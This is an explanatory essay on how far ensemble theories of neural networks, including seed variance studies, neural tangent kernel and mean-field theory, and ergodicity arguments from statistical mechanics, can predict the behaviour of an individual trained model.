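Winer and Hanin's calculations suggest that, for untrained networks with one hidden layer of sine units, the inputs with the most extreme outputs lie in a small number of separate clusters. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. In spin glasses with this property, some large-scale quantities vary from one sample to the next however big the samples are. One example is the similarity between two arrangements of spins drawn at random from the same sample. Winer and Hanin found no sign of replica symmetry breaking in the ReLU and tanh networks they examined, so whether concentration holds can depend on architectural details as well as size.

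Wu and colleagues use "quenched" more loosely, to mean fixed weights and random inputs. This sense involves no logarithm, so averaging their fixed-weight averages over all networks gives exactly the ensemble average, although individual networks still differ from it.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A recipe can also produce networks none of which performs like their average. Suppose the training data fit two rules, A and B, which give different answers to a set of new questions, and only A's answers are correct. Half the seeds produce a network that follows A, and the other half produce one that follows B. The ensemble average accuracy on the new questions is 50%, but each network scores either 100% or 0%.

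Adding weights doesn't reduce the spread, because it comes from a single choice that affects the whole network. More training runs don't help predict an individual network either. After 400 runs, a researcher would know the ensemble average to within about 2.5 percentage points but would still have only a 50% chance of predicting which rule the next network follows. However, testing that network on a single new question would reveal its rule.

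The same situation occurs in magnets. Below a certain temperature and with no outside field, the magnetisation of a piece of iron with a single magnetic domain points up or down with equal probability. The average magnetisation is zero, which describes neither case, so physicists treat "up" and "down" as separate phases and compute averages within each. With the same approach, the argument from statistical mechanics still works for neural networks if someone can list the possible rules and find out which one a network follows. This is easy with two known rules, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

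McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give an early example in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of the final classifying layer and in the random batches of training examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

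The models that failed on such questions did something close to comparing the words in the two sentences. Later researchers found that these models and the more successful ones lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the general problem underspecification, meaning that a training task leaves open which of several solutions a network will learn.

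*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner split in small transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. A model can choose which word to move to the front by using either the sentence's grammatical structure or its word order. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but in "The unicorn that can swim does move", the structural rule moves "does" while the word-order rule moves "can", which comes first. All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data encouraged one or the other.

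Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds in each setting and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the structural rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. The larger models each behaved more regularly than the smaller ones but differed more from one another, the opposite of what concentration would suggest. Some seeds learned the word-order rule even when all the other sentences favoured the structural one.

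### What agrees across seeds and what does not

Repeated training is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined the initial weights and which examples went into each training batch. Apart from two runs at the largest size, models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

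The models agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5 on two science tests. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions and different answers to the rest, even if their scores are equal. Early in training kappa was about 0.7, perhaps because all the models started with the same wrong answers.

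How closely models trained with different seeds appear to agree depends on the measure. Some earlier studies correlated the models' predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two models' predictions can be almost perfectly correlated even when one model is more confident than the other. It instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if both models give every possible next token the same probability.

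Some of the variation in test scores between runs comes from which questions the test happens to contain. If two models with the same true error rate make mistakes on different questions, they will usually get different scores on any particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality. Its experiment used 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole distribution of possible questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences in quality. The smaller model's error rate over the whole distribution was close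 to self-averaging across runs, but the larger model's was not, because its training was less stable.

When an ability appears suddenly as models grow, runs of the same size can split into groups. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the proportion of successful models and their average score rose gradually, although the most common score jumped suddenly. A single run could therefore give a very different impression from the smooth change in the probability of success across the ensemble.

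They found similar groups in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights 80 times, each time training it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero. At 10% MMLU, one group still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20% MMLU, all 80 scored about 25% or better. A larger model with 1.5 billion weights did so consistently at 10% MMLU.

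The two groups also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not create them. The distribution of training loss across the same kind of models had a single smooth peak. The experiment is weaker evidence than 80 complete training runs would be, and much of the difference between the groups was in whether a model answered in the required format. Still, it shows that training loss can concentrate across models even when an ability does not.

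The point in training at which a model learns a skill also varies between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten seeds of each size of Pythia and checked when each model learned to continue a repeated sequence. In one task the text counted from 1 to 9, started again at 1 and stopped at 8, so the next number should be 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. They learned it at different points in training, though earlier on average in the larger models.

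The researchers traced the jump to a few attention heads, the components of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model just after it had acquired a skill and inserted them into the version saved just before, which restored most of the missing performance. A skill like this depends on a few parts rather than an average over all of them, so it is more like the sum with one dominant term than the pressure of a gas.

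In these experiments, larger models acquired the repetition skill and the multiple-choice format more reliably. But in the question-formation task, where either of two rules fitted the training examples, larger models split more sharply between the two rules. Greater size is therefore a better reason to expect that a model will learn something it needs to fit the data than to expect that it will learn a particular rule when more than one fits.

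Some internal features also recur across training runs with different random seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small language model's components respond to different kinds of token and found very similar large-scale patterns in four seeds. The maps also differed in places. The researchers studied only one seed closely and don't know what caused the differences.

### Equal performance from different computations

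*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences in behaviour arise because networks learn different algorithms. If the test questions resemble the training data, networks with different algorithms may all pass. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance that widely used general systems are safe, and that researchers need to understand the structures inside the networks and how the data produce them.

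They compare developers to chemical engineers, who control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used in training, so developers can predict a new model's loss. But unlike the engineers, developers don't know the exact properties of the product in advance. On this view, the argument from statistical mechanics may hold for the loss but fail for the behaviour that matters to safety.

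Statistical theory can also say something about which solution training prefers. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that results from updating an initial distribution on the training data. Each set of weights receives its initial probability multiplied by exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of examples. This is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/n. Leaving out smaller terms, the region around a solution has

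log probability = constant − n × loss − λ log n

where λ measures complexity. Simple solutions have a lower λ because a larger volume of nearby weights works almost as well.

Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a complex one's, but its λ is 5 lower. The posterior favours the simple solution as long as 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which holds up to about 4,200 examples. At 1,000 examples the odds in its favour are about 45 billion to one, and at 10,000 the odds against it exceed 10²³ to one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be a shortcut that only approximates what the developers wanted, even if unlimited data would single out the intended behaviour.

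These odds are so extreme that, if training drew networks from the posterior, nearly all seeds would learn the same rule except close to the crossover. But Zhao and colleagues found that seeds split between the two rules in the question-formation task when 10%, 90% or 100% of the other sentences favoured the structural rule. This suggests that their training runs did not draw networks from a single posterior, though the splits could also arise if the two rules happened to be almost equally complex.

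Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights that the posterior favours. They cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler, general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the data. The theory would suggest this order if more training steps act like more examples. They also consider the objection that practical methods are enough, since developers have built capable models with almost no such theory. They reply that engineers built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics, but that the engines became dangerous as they ran at higher pressures. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

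### Whether the network at hand is typical

A correct ensemble average can still be a poor prediction for a particular network if that network is not a random draw from the ensemble. Developers may train several models and keep the best. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Developers also abandon runs that go wrong, so the networks in use come from a different ensemble than the training recipe alone would produce. Someone who plants a behaviour in a network makes it atypical in a way that no study of training runs without tampering would reveal.

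A network may also be typical in most respects and unusual in others. Suppose networks have 1,000 independent behaviours, each unusual in 1% of networks. The average network then has ten unusual behaviours, and only about one in 23,000 has none. The typicality premise is therefore much easier to defend for a single quantity chosen in advance than for everything a network might do.

The two exceptions among the 50 Pythia runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, are examples of atypical draws. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and they ended with unusually low accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their next-token probabilities also differed much more from those of the other runs than the other runs' probabilities differed from one another.

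Van der Wal and colleagues used simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, to divide training into five stages. The two unusual runs departed from the normal sequence of stages long before their accuracy fell. Among the models with 410 million weights, the time each run spent in each stage accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy, although this was a fit to only ten runs, two of which were extreme. A reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Among the models with 160 million weights, where no run had gone wrong, the same method accounted for only 3% of the variation.

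## Predictions from the theory of very wide networks

The argument from statistical mechanics requires a known distribution of networks. Theorists can describe this distribution best when the width, the number of units in each layer, grows without limit. They can then calculate how the whole population of networks behaves before and after training, and check the results against networks of finite size.

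### Random weights and the Gaussian process

Consider a network with two inputs and N hidden ReLU units. Each unit has two input weights, u and v, and one output weight, a:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1/√N) × sum over all units of a × ReLU(ux₁ + vx₂)

Suppose every weight is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. On a fixed input such as (1, 1), the output is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution. Dividing this sum by √N keeps its variance constant as N grows, and by the central limit theorem its distribution over random weights approaches a normal distribution. The outputs on several inputs likewise approach a joint normal distribution. A random function whose outputs on every finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution is called a Gaussian process.

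The mean output is zero, so the covariance between the outputs on each pair of inputs, called the kernel K, describes the process completely. Terms from different units average to zero, so K is the average of ReLU(ux₁ + vx₂) × ReLU(ux₁′ + vx₂′) over the random weights of one unit.

On the input (1, 1), the sum u + v has variance 2. Its square is 2 on average, and ReLU keeps only the positive half, so the variance of the output is 1. On (1, −1) the unit's sum is u − v, which is independent of u + v. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, which are both 1/√π, so the covariance is 1/π, or 0.32. For any two inputs of lengths |x| and |x′| with an angle θ between them,

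K(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

If a random wide network outputs 1 on (1, 1), the best forecast for its output on (1, −1) is 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

For deeper networks, Huang and Deng give a rule for calculating each layer's kernel from the previous layer's, using the same kind of average. If the weights are scaled to keep the variance at 1, the correlation between the outputs on these two inputs rises from 0.32 with one hidden layer to 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. In a very wide network, the kernel measured from that network's hidden units is close to its average over random weights, but the output still varies from one random network to another.

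### Why the weights barely move

Now suppose gradient descent trains the network to output 5 on (1, 1). A small change in one weight changes the output by only about 1/√N times as much. But if all the weights move by about 1/√N in directions that bring the output closer to 5, their effects add up to about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. A wide network can therefore change its output substantially while every weight stays close to its initial value. The output weights, which start with a size of about 1, move by about 0.25 if N is 100 and by about 0.025 if N is 10,000.

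Because the weights hardly move, the gradient of the output hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. The effect that correcting the output on x′ has on the output on x then depends only on how similar the two gradients are:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). At infinite width it is the same for almost all initial weights and stays constant throughout training. In the example, Θ is 2 for (1, 1) with itself and 1/π for (1, 1) with (1, −1). Raising the output on (1, 1) by 1 therefore raises the output on (1, −1) by 0.16, and after training

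output on (1, −1) = initial output on (1, −1) + 0.16 × (5 − initial output on (1, 1))

The result averages 0.80 over initial weights, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and a wider network has the same spread. The theory gives both numbers exactly, but predicting a particular network's output also requires its two initial outputs, which depend on its initial weights.

With many training examples, the formula becomes

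f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the initial network, X the list of training inputs and y the correct answers. Θ(X, X) is a table of the kernel between all pairs of training inputs, and its inverse prevents similar examples from counting twice. Statisticians call this kernel regression. It lets theorists calculate a learning curve, the expected test error for each number of training examples, and Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict the test performance of linearised networks.

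### Features that a fixed kernel cannot learn

The outputs of the hidden units, which researchers call features, also barely change during training in this limit. The theory therefore leaves out feature learning, which matters greatly for a task such as sparse parity, in which the inputs are +1 or −1 and the correct answer is the product of a few of them, say four out of a hundred. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all hundred inputs alike, and training cannot change it. A real network can learn to put larger weights on the four that matter, so it needs fewer examples.

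*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which networks with fixed kernels did not match the best performance per unit of computation of feature-learning networks. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear, so the NTK may be a better guide to small adjustments of a trained model than to its original training.

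Theorists can keep feature learning at infinite width by dividing the output by N instead of √N. The output then starts close to zero, and the weights have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width. Simon and colleagues call the √N regime "lazy" and the N regime "rich". They reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the output by 30 left the weights almost unchanged during training, although the loss fell. When the output was multiplied by 0.1 instead, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units.

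### Self-consistent equations

In the rich regime the units affect one another, because each changes the error that the others are trained to reduce. Mean-field theory replaces all these interactions with their average effect. Physicists use the same approximation for magnets. In a simple model, each spin responds to the average magnetisation m of the others, with an interaction strength J, so m must satisfy

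m = tanh(Jm)

The equation is self-consistent because the average that acts on each spin must equal the average that the spins produce. When J is 0.5, the equation's only solution is m = 0. When J is 2, there are also solutions at m = 0.96 and m = −0.96, and the magnet settles into one of these two. A quantity such as m, which summarises the state of the whole system, is called an order parameter.

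In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) apply this method to a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units that learns sparse parity. Their order parameter measures how much of the correct function the network's output contains. They assume a value for it, calculate the distribution of one unit's weights, use that distribution to calculate a new value, and repeat until the value stops changing. The theory predicts that the network learns no features until the number of training examples reaches a critical value, at which point feature learning starts suddenly.

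Trained networks showed this transition, but afterwards their error fell much faster than the theory predicted. Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to units that start with slightly better weights. These units improve fastest and reduce the error left for the others to learn from, so a few units specialise while most stay near their initial state. An average over identical units does not capture this. When the researchers let the theory adjust how strongly the units could use each input, its learning curves quantitatively matched those of the trained networks across different amounts of data and noise. They trained the networks with artificial noise that makes the final weights follow a Gibbs distribution, which ordinary SGD does not necessarily produce.

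In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculate the lowest error that any method could achieve when a network learns to imitate another with the same architecture and random weights. Their theory assumes a width proportional to the number of inputs and about as many training examples as weights, which is closer to the proportions of language models than unlimited width with a fixed dataset. They compared it with a two-layer network of 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, averaging the measured error over ten random tasks. The network had only about 11,000 weights but a lower error than a model with 33,750 fixed random features. However, they started the network close to the correct solution, and found that practical algorithms can get stuck at worse ones. The calculated error is therefore a lower limit and does not predict what SGD will achieve.

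### Following one neuron through training

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) applies the same idea to the whole course of training. Physicists developed it for disordered magnets. As Huang and Deng explain, it replaces millions of interacting weights with a random process for one representative neuron (another word for a unit). Its order parameters include the similarity between the features of any two inputs at any two times. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) gives the equation for h(x, t), the sum that the neuron receives on input x at time t before it applies its nonlinear function:

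h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ ∫∫ [A + p(x′) Δ(x′, t′) Φ(x, x′, t, t′)] g(x′, t′) dx′ dt′

Here u is a normally distributed random term, and the integral adds up the effects of training on all inputs x′ at all earlier times t′. Inside the integral, p(x′) is the probability of drawing x′, Δ is the network's error on x′, Φ is the similarity of the previous layer's features, and g is the gradient signal that reaches the neuron. The response function A describes how earlier changes affect later ones. The strength of feature learning is set by γ, and at γ = 0 only u remains, as in the lazy regime.

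To solve the equations, researchers guess Φ and the other averages, simulate many random copies of the neuron, recalculate the averages from the copies, and repeat until the guessed and recalculated averages agree. This can take a lot of computation. For 300 training examples and 1,000 time steps, a full table of Φ has 90 billion entries per layer.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, avoid tracking the whole history for networks trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. At the end of training, this pull must balance the gradient of the loss. With λ as the strength of the weight decay, each weight then equals 1/λ times the sum, over the training examples, of the error multiplied by the gradient of the output. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights by the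 gradient and adding up gives the output times the number of layers. Combining these two facts,

f(x) = (1/λL) × sum over training examples of error × Θ(x, xᵢ)

where L is the number of layers and Θ now uses the final, learned gradients. The result is kernel regression again, but with a kernel adapted to the data.

Lauditi and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network of 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The formula matched the network's outputs on test images when training included weight decay, but failed without it, because the final weights then still depended on the initial ones.

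This experiment compares individual outputs, which a learning curve does not show. In the rich limit, random differences between initial weights average out, so infinitely wide networks trained in the same way all compute the same function. Real networks trained in the same way can compute different functions, as the small transformers did when they learned opposite grammatical rules from different seeds. In practice, the theory mostly predicts averages, such as the expected error of networks trained with a given procedure and data distribution. It does not predict how a deployed language model will answer a particular prompt.

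### How far real networks are from the limit

In the one-layer example, the kernel measured from a single network of width N has a relative standard deviation of √(5/N), which is 22% at width 100 and 2.2% at width 10,000. Averages over many networks converge faster, with errors of order 1/N. For example, the average fourth power of the output exceeds its value for a bell curve by 5% at width 100 and by 0.05% at width 10,000.

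These deviations accumulate with depth. In a random ReLU network whose weights are scaled to preserve the signal's average squared size, each layer multiplies the squared size by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. After L layers, the relative variance of the squared size is (1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 1, which depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

| Width | Hidden layers | Relative standard deviation of squared signal size |
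|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,140% |

Transformers limit this growth with residual connections, which add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing it. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to extend such networks to infinite depth, dividing each layer's contribution either by the depth or by the square root of the depth. The signal changes smoothly from layer to layer in the first case and randomly in the second. The two limits lead transformers to different solutions, and it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

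According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the rich infinite-width limit describes wide image networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the dataset is large compared with the model. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, but a language model cannot do so with trillions of tokens. Theories of large models therefore need to let data and width grow together, as Barbier and colleagues do.

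Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, doubt that any theory will account for every choice of architecture, data and training procedure. They instead estimate how the number of examples a network needs grows with its size and the number of inputs. Suppose a random network has probability p of already matching the target function well. In their setting, training on P examples can raise the logarithm of this probability by at most Pk/2κ, where k is the average initial squared error and κ measures the noise. Successful learning is therefore likely only if

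P ≥ (2κ/k) × (−log p), approximately

With κ = k = 1, if one random network in e⁵⁰⁰ matches a function, learning that function would take at least about 1,000 examples. The bound is not useful when the noise is close to zero. Rubin and colleagues approximate p for three-layer networks and attention heads, and use the approximation to predict which layers will learn features.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

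Simon and colleagues see infinite-width theory as one part of their proposed learning mechanics. They also cite exactly solvable models, regularities that appear across architectures, and simple empirical laws as evidence for it.

One of these laws concerns the sharpness of the loss, its greatest curvature in any direction. When researchers train typical networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there approximately. On a quadratic loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts once c exceeds 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, one can predict a sharpness of about 200 for an individual training run, without averaging over an ensemble, but one cannot tell from this number what the network has learned.

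Developers can also use width theory to choose learning rates. The best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider under the standard scaling of weights, but stays nearly constant under a scaling derived from the rich limit. Developers can therefore find it using small models and reuse it for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because the width of real models is much smaller than the size of their datasets.

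Much of this work relies on the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. If so, making a network finite should save computation but usually worsen its performance. The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Infinitely wide networks can learn features if their output is divided by N, so feature learning does not require finite width. The network of Göring and colleagues is therefore not a counterexample, although under the standard scaling it learns features only at finite width.

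Simon and colleagues also describe how this theory could help mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that only a few features are active on any input, and that particular components implement particular computations. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how the mechanisms form. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* gives one possible use. If a feature appears only above a certain amount of data, scaling arguments could estimate that threshold, below which tools that assume stable features may fail.

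In return, interpretability research gives theorists findings to explain. But Simon and colleagues concede that equations about weights and gradients are too low-level to resolve questions about meaning by themselves. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a third level, which they compare to psychology, and consider learning mechanics the approach furthest from that level.

### Whether the theory leaves out what matters in the data

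Critics object that most results about wide networks barely depend on the training data. A rule for setting the learning rate works about equally well for sensible text and for gibberish, so it can't explain abilities a network learns only from sensible text.

This is largely true of the NTK. Its kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, so shuffling the labels would not change it. Mean-field theories are different because the features they predict depend on the task. Göring and colleagues calculate their averages from the actual training set, and Lauditi and colleagues use a kernel that adapts to the images and their labels.

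The critics can reply that the data still enter these theories only as raw input. The same equations apply to English text and to random characters. Someone who could solve them might correctly predict that a network will generalise from the English text but not the random characters, but would not learn which features of English make this possible. The tests so far also use data with little of the structure that matters in language, such as random inputs, parity functions and two classes of small images.

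Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The theory of learning would then translate facts about the data into predictions about the network. Researchers have already done something close to this for arithmetic modulo a fixed number, where the answers repeat like the hours on a clock. Interpretability researchers found that small networks solve these problems using sine and cosine waves, and theorists have since worked out why training leads to that solution. Simon and colleagues list finding the relevant structure in natural data, such as text, as an open problem.

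## What ergodicity would mean for a network

Mean-field theories and the Gibbs distribution describe populations of networks, but a developer usually has a single training run. Ergodicity would connect the two. A process is ergodic if one run, followed long enough, visits states in the proportions given by a single stationary distribution, meaning one that the process leaves unchanged.

The exact definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011), compares two averages of a quantity f. The time average follows one run through its states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on:

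time average = limit of [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ₋₁)] / k as k grows

The space average is the average of f over all states, weighted by the stationary distribution. The process is ergodic if the time average equals the space average for every f with a finite average and for almost every starting state, meaning all but a set of total probability zero. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that the time average exists for almost every starting state. The two averages are equal unless the states split into separate groups, each with positive probability, that the process can never leave.

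A clock hand that jumps in whole hours shows the difference. If it jumps five hours at a time, it visits all twelve hours before repeating, so its average position is 6.5 wherever it starts. If it jumps four hours at a time, it visits only three. From 12 it goes to 4 and 8, averaging 8, and from 1 it goes to 5 and 9, averaging 5. The space average is still 6.5, but no starting hour gives that average.

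The clock hand that jumps five hours at a time is ergodic, but we can calculate exactly where it will be after a million jumps. An ergodic system can therefore be exactly predictable. Its later states can also stay correlated with its starting point, unless it has a stronger property called mixing.

### A magnet that keeps its direction

A magnet below its critical temperature is the standard physical example of broken ergodicity. In the mean-field model with interaction strength J = 2, the magnetisation settles at 0.96 or −0.96. Its time average is one of these two numbers, but the average over the Gibbs distribution is zero.

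Strictly speaking, this holds only for an infinitely large magnet. A finite one occasionally reverses, but it must first pass through states with no magnetisation. In this model, those states are less probable than the magnetised ones by a factor of roughly exp(0.33N) for N spins. If the spins update a billion times a second, a magnet of 100 spins reverses about once every few days, while one of 200 spins takes hundreds of billions of years. Both are ergodic over infinite time, but nobody could observe this in the larger one. Knowing that a process is ergodic is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long it takes to explore its states.

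### The dispute over gases

Physicists have argued for over a century about whether ergodicity explains the success of statistical mechanics. In the traditional argument, measurements are slow compared with molecular motion, so a pressure gauge averages over a huge number of collisions and its reading should be close to the infinite time average. If the gas is ergodic, the time average equals the ensemble average, which physicists can calculate. Badino (2005), in *The Foundational Role of Ergodic Theory*, describes comparing these two averages as the problem on which the foundation of statistical mechanics rests.

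The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets out several objections. An average over a finite time, even a long one, can differ greatly from the infinite-time average. If instruments recorded infinite-time averages, which are constant, nobody would see a gas change. And many systems that statistical mechanics describes well are not ergodic. The molecules of a solid vibrate around fixed positions and reach only a small part of the available states, and even the ideal gas is not ergodic. The encyclopedia cites a 1996 paper by the philosophers John Earman and Miklós Rédei for the conclusion that ergodicity cannot be the general explanation.

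The time required is another difficulty. If each of 100 molecules can be in the left or right half of a box, there are 2^100 arrangements, as many as there are 100-bit inputs. Visiting them all at a billion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Yet a real gas spreads through its container almost at once, and its pressure becomes steady long before it has passed through all its states.

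The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin offered an explanation that relies on the large number of molecules. He considered quantities that are sums of one term per molecule, such as the number of molecules in the left half of the box. With 100 molecules, that half holds between 49% and 51% of them in only 24% of arrangements. With a million molecules, it does so in all but about one arrangement in 10⁸⁸. Almost all states then give nearly the same value, so the system doesn't have to visit them all. Khinchin acknowledged that such sums are too restrictive for realistic systems, whose molecules interact. He also kept the doubtful assumption that observations yield averages over infinite time.

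The typicality account drops that assumption. Its supporters, including the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein, argue that equilibrium states make up nearly all the available states, so a gas that starts elsewhere is almost certain to move into them. Critics, including the philosopher Roman Frigg, reply that counting states doesn't show where a system will go. If the laws of motion left every molecule where it was, equilibrium states would be just as numerous, but a gas in the left half of a box would stay there. Frigg concludes in *Statistical mechanics, thermodynamics, and reduction* that the typicality account fails, although other philosophers deny that it needs any extra assumption about motion.

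He and Charlotte Werndl instead propose a weaker form of ergodicity in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013). A system is epsilon-ergodic if it is ergodic on all its states except a small fraction ε. They argue that this is enough to explain the behaviour of gases, and cite evidence that relevant systems meet the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the idea still leaves out large classes of systems.

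The dispute is unresolved. But solids behave predictably without being ergodic, so by analogy, showing that training isn't ergodic would not prove that a network's coarse behaviour is unpredictable.

### Three processes that could be ergodic

A deployed network with fixed weights doesn't move through its weight space, so "ergodic" has to describe some process involving the network. There are three candidates, and ergodicity in each would justify a different inference.

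| What changes | What the time average covers | What ergodicity would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Weights during training | Successive weights in one endless run | Using one long run instead of many separate ones |
| Training data | Successive examples from one source | Estimating averages over everything the source can produce from a long sample |
| Text during generation | Successive contexts produced by one fixed network | Estimating the long-run frequency of each token from one long output, whatever the prompt |

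A developer can treat a long training sample as representative only if the data stream is ergodic. A non-ergodic source might, for example, select English or French at random and then use that language forever. Half of its possible streams would be French, but a sample from any one stream would contain only one language, however long the sample was.

Even when a stream is ergodic, dependence between neighbouring examples reduces the information in it. If a measured quantity has a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours, and the correlation fades by the same factor at each further step, a million examples determine its average only as well as about 5,000 independent ones. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds on a language model's error that account for such dependence. The paper also shows how little of the possible text any sample covers.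 OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, while its vocabulary and context length allow about 10⁹⁶³² combinations of a full context and a next token. An ergodic stream would eventually visit every combination that its source can produce, but no real training run is long enough for that.

### Language models as Markov chains

The clearest result about ergodicity in language models concerns text generation viewed as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The state is the context, the text the model can currently see. Each step adds a token and, once the context window is full, drops the oldest.

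Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", and a context window of one word. After "yes" it produces "yes" with probability 0.9, and after "no" it produces "yes" with probability 0.3. If p is the long-run proportion of "yes", then p = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), so p = 0.75. Each new word multiplies the influence of the first word by 0.6. After ten new words, the probability of "yes" is within half a percentage point of 75%, whichever word came first.

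Zekri and colleagues prove that any such model has a unique stationary distribution if its vocabulary and sliding window are finite and its last layer is a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. The reason is that, from any full window of K tokens, the model has some chance of writing any other sequence of K tokens in the next K steps. The full windows therefore can't split into groups that the model never leaves. They also bound the speed of convergence. For n ≥ K, the probability of reaching a given context after n steps differs from its stationary probability by at most

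(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows written and ε is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps.

One test of the idea used a small transformer with a window of three, trained on 40 binary digits. It reached its stationary distribution in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million.

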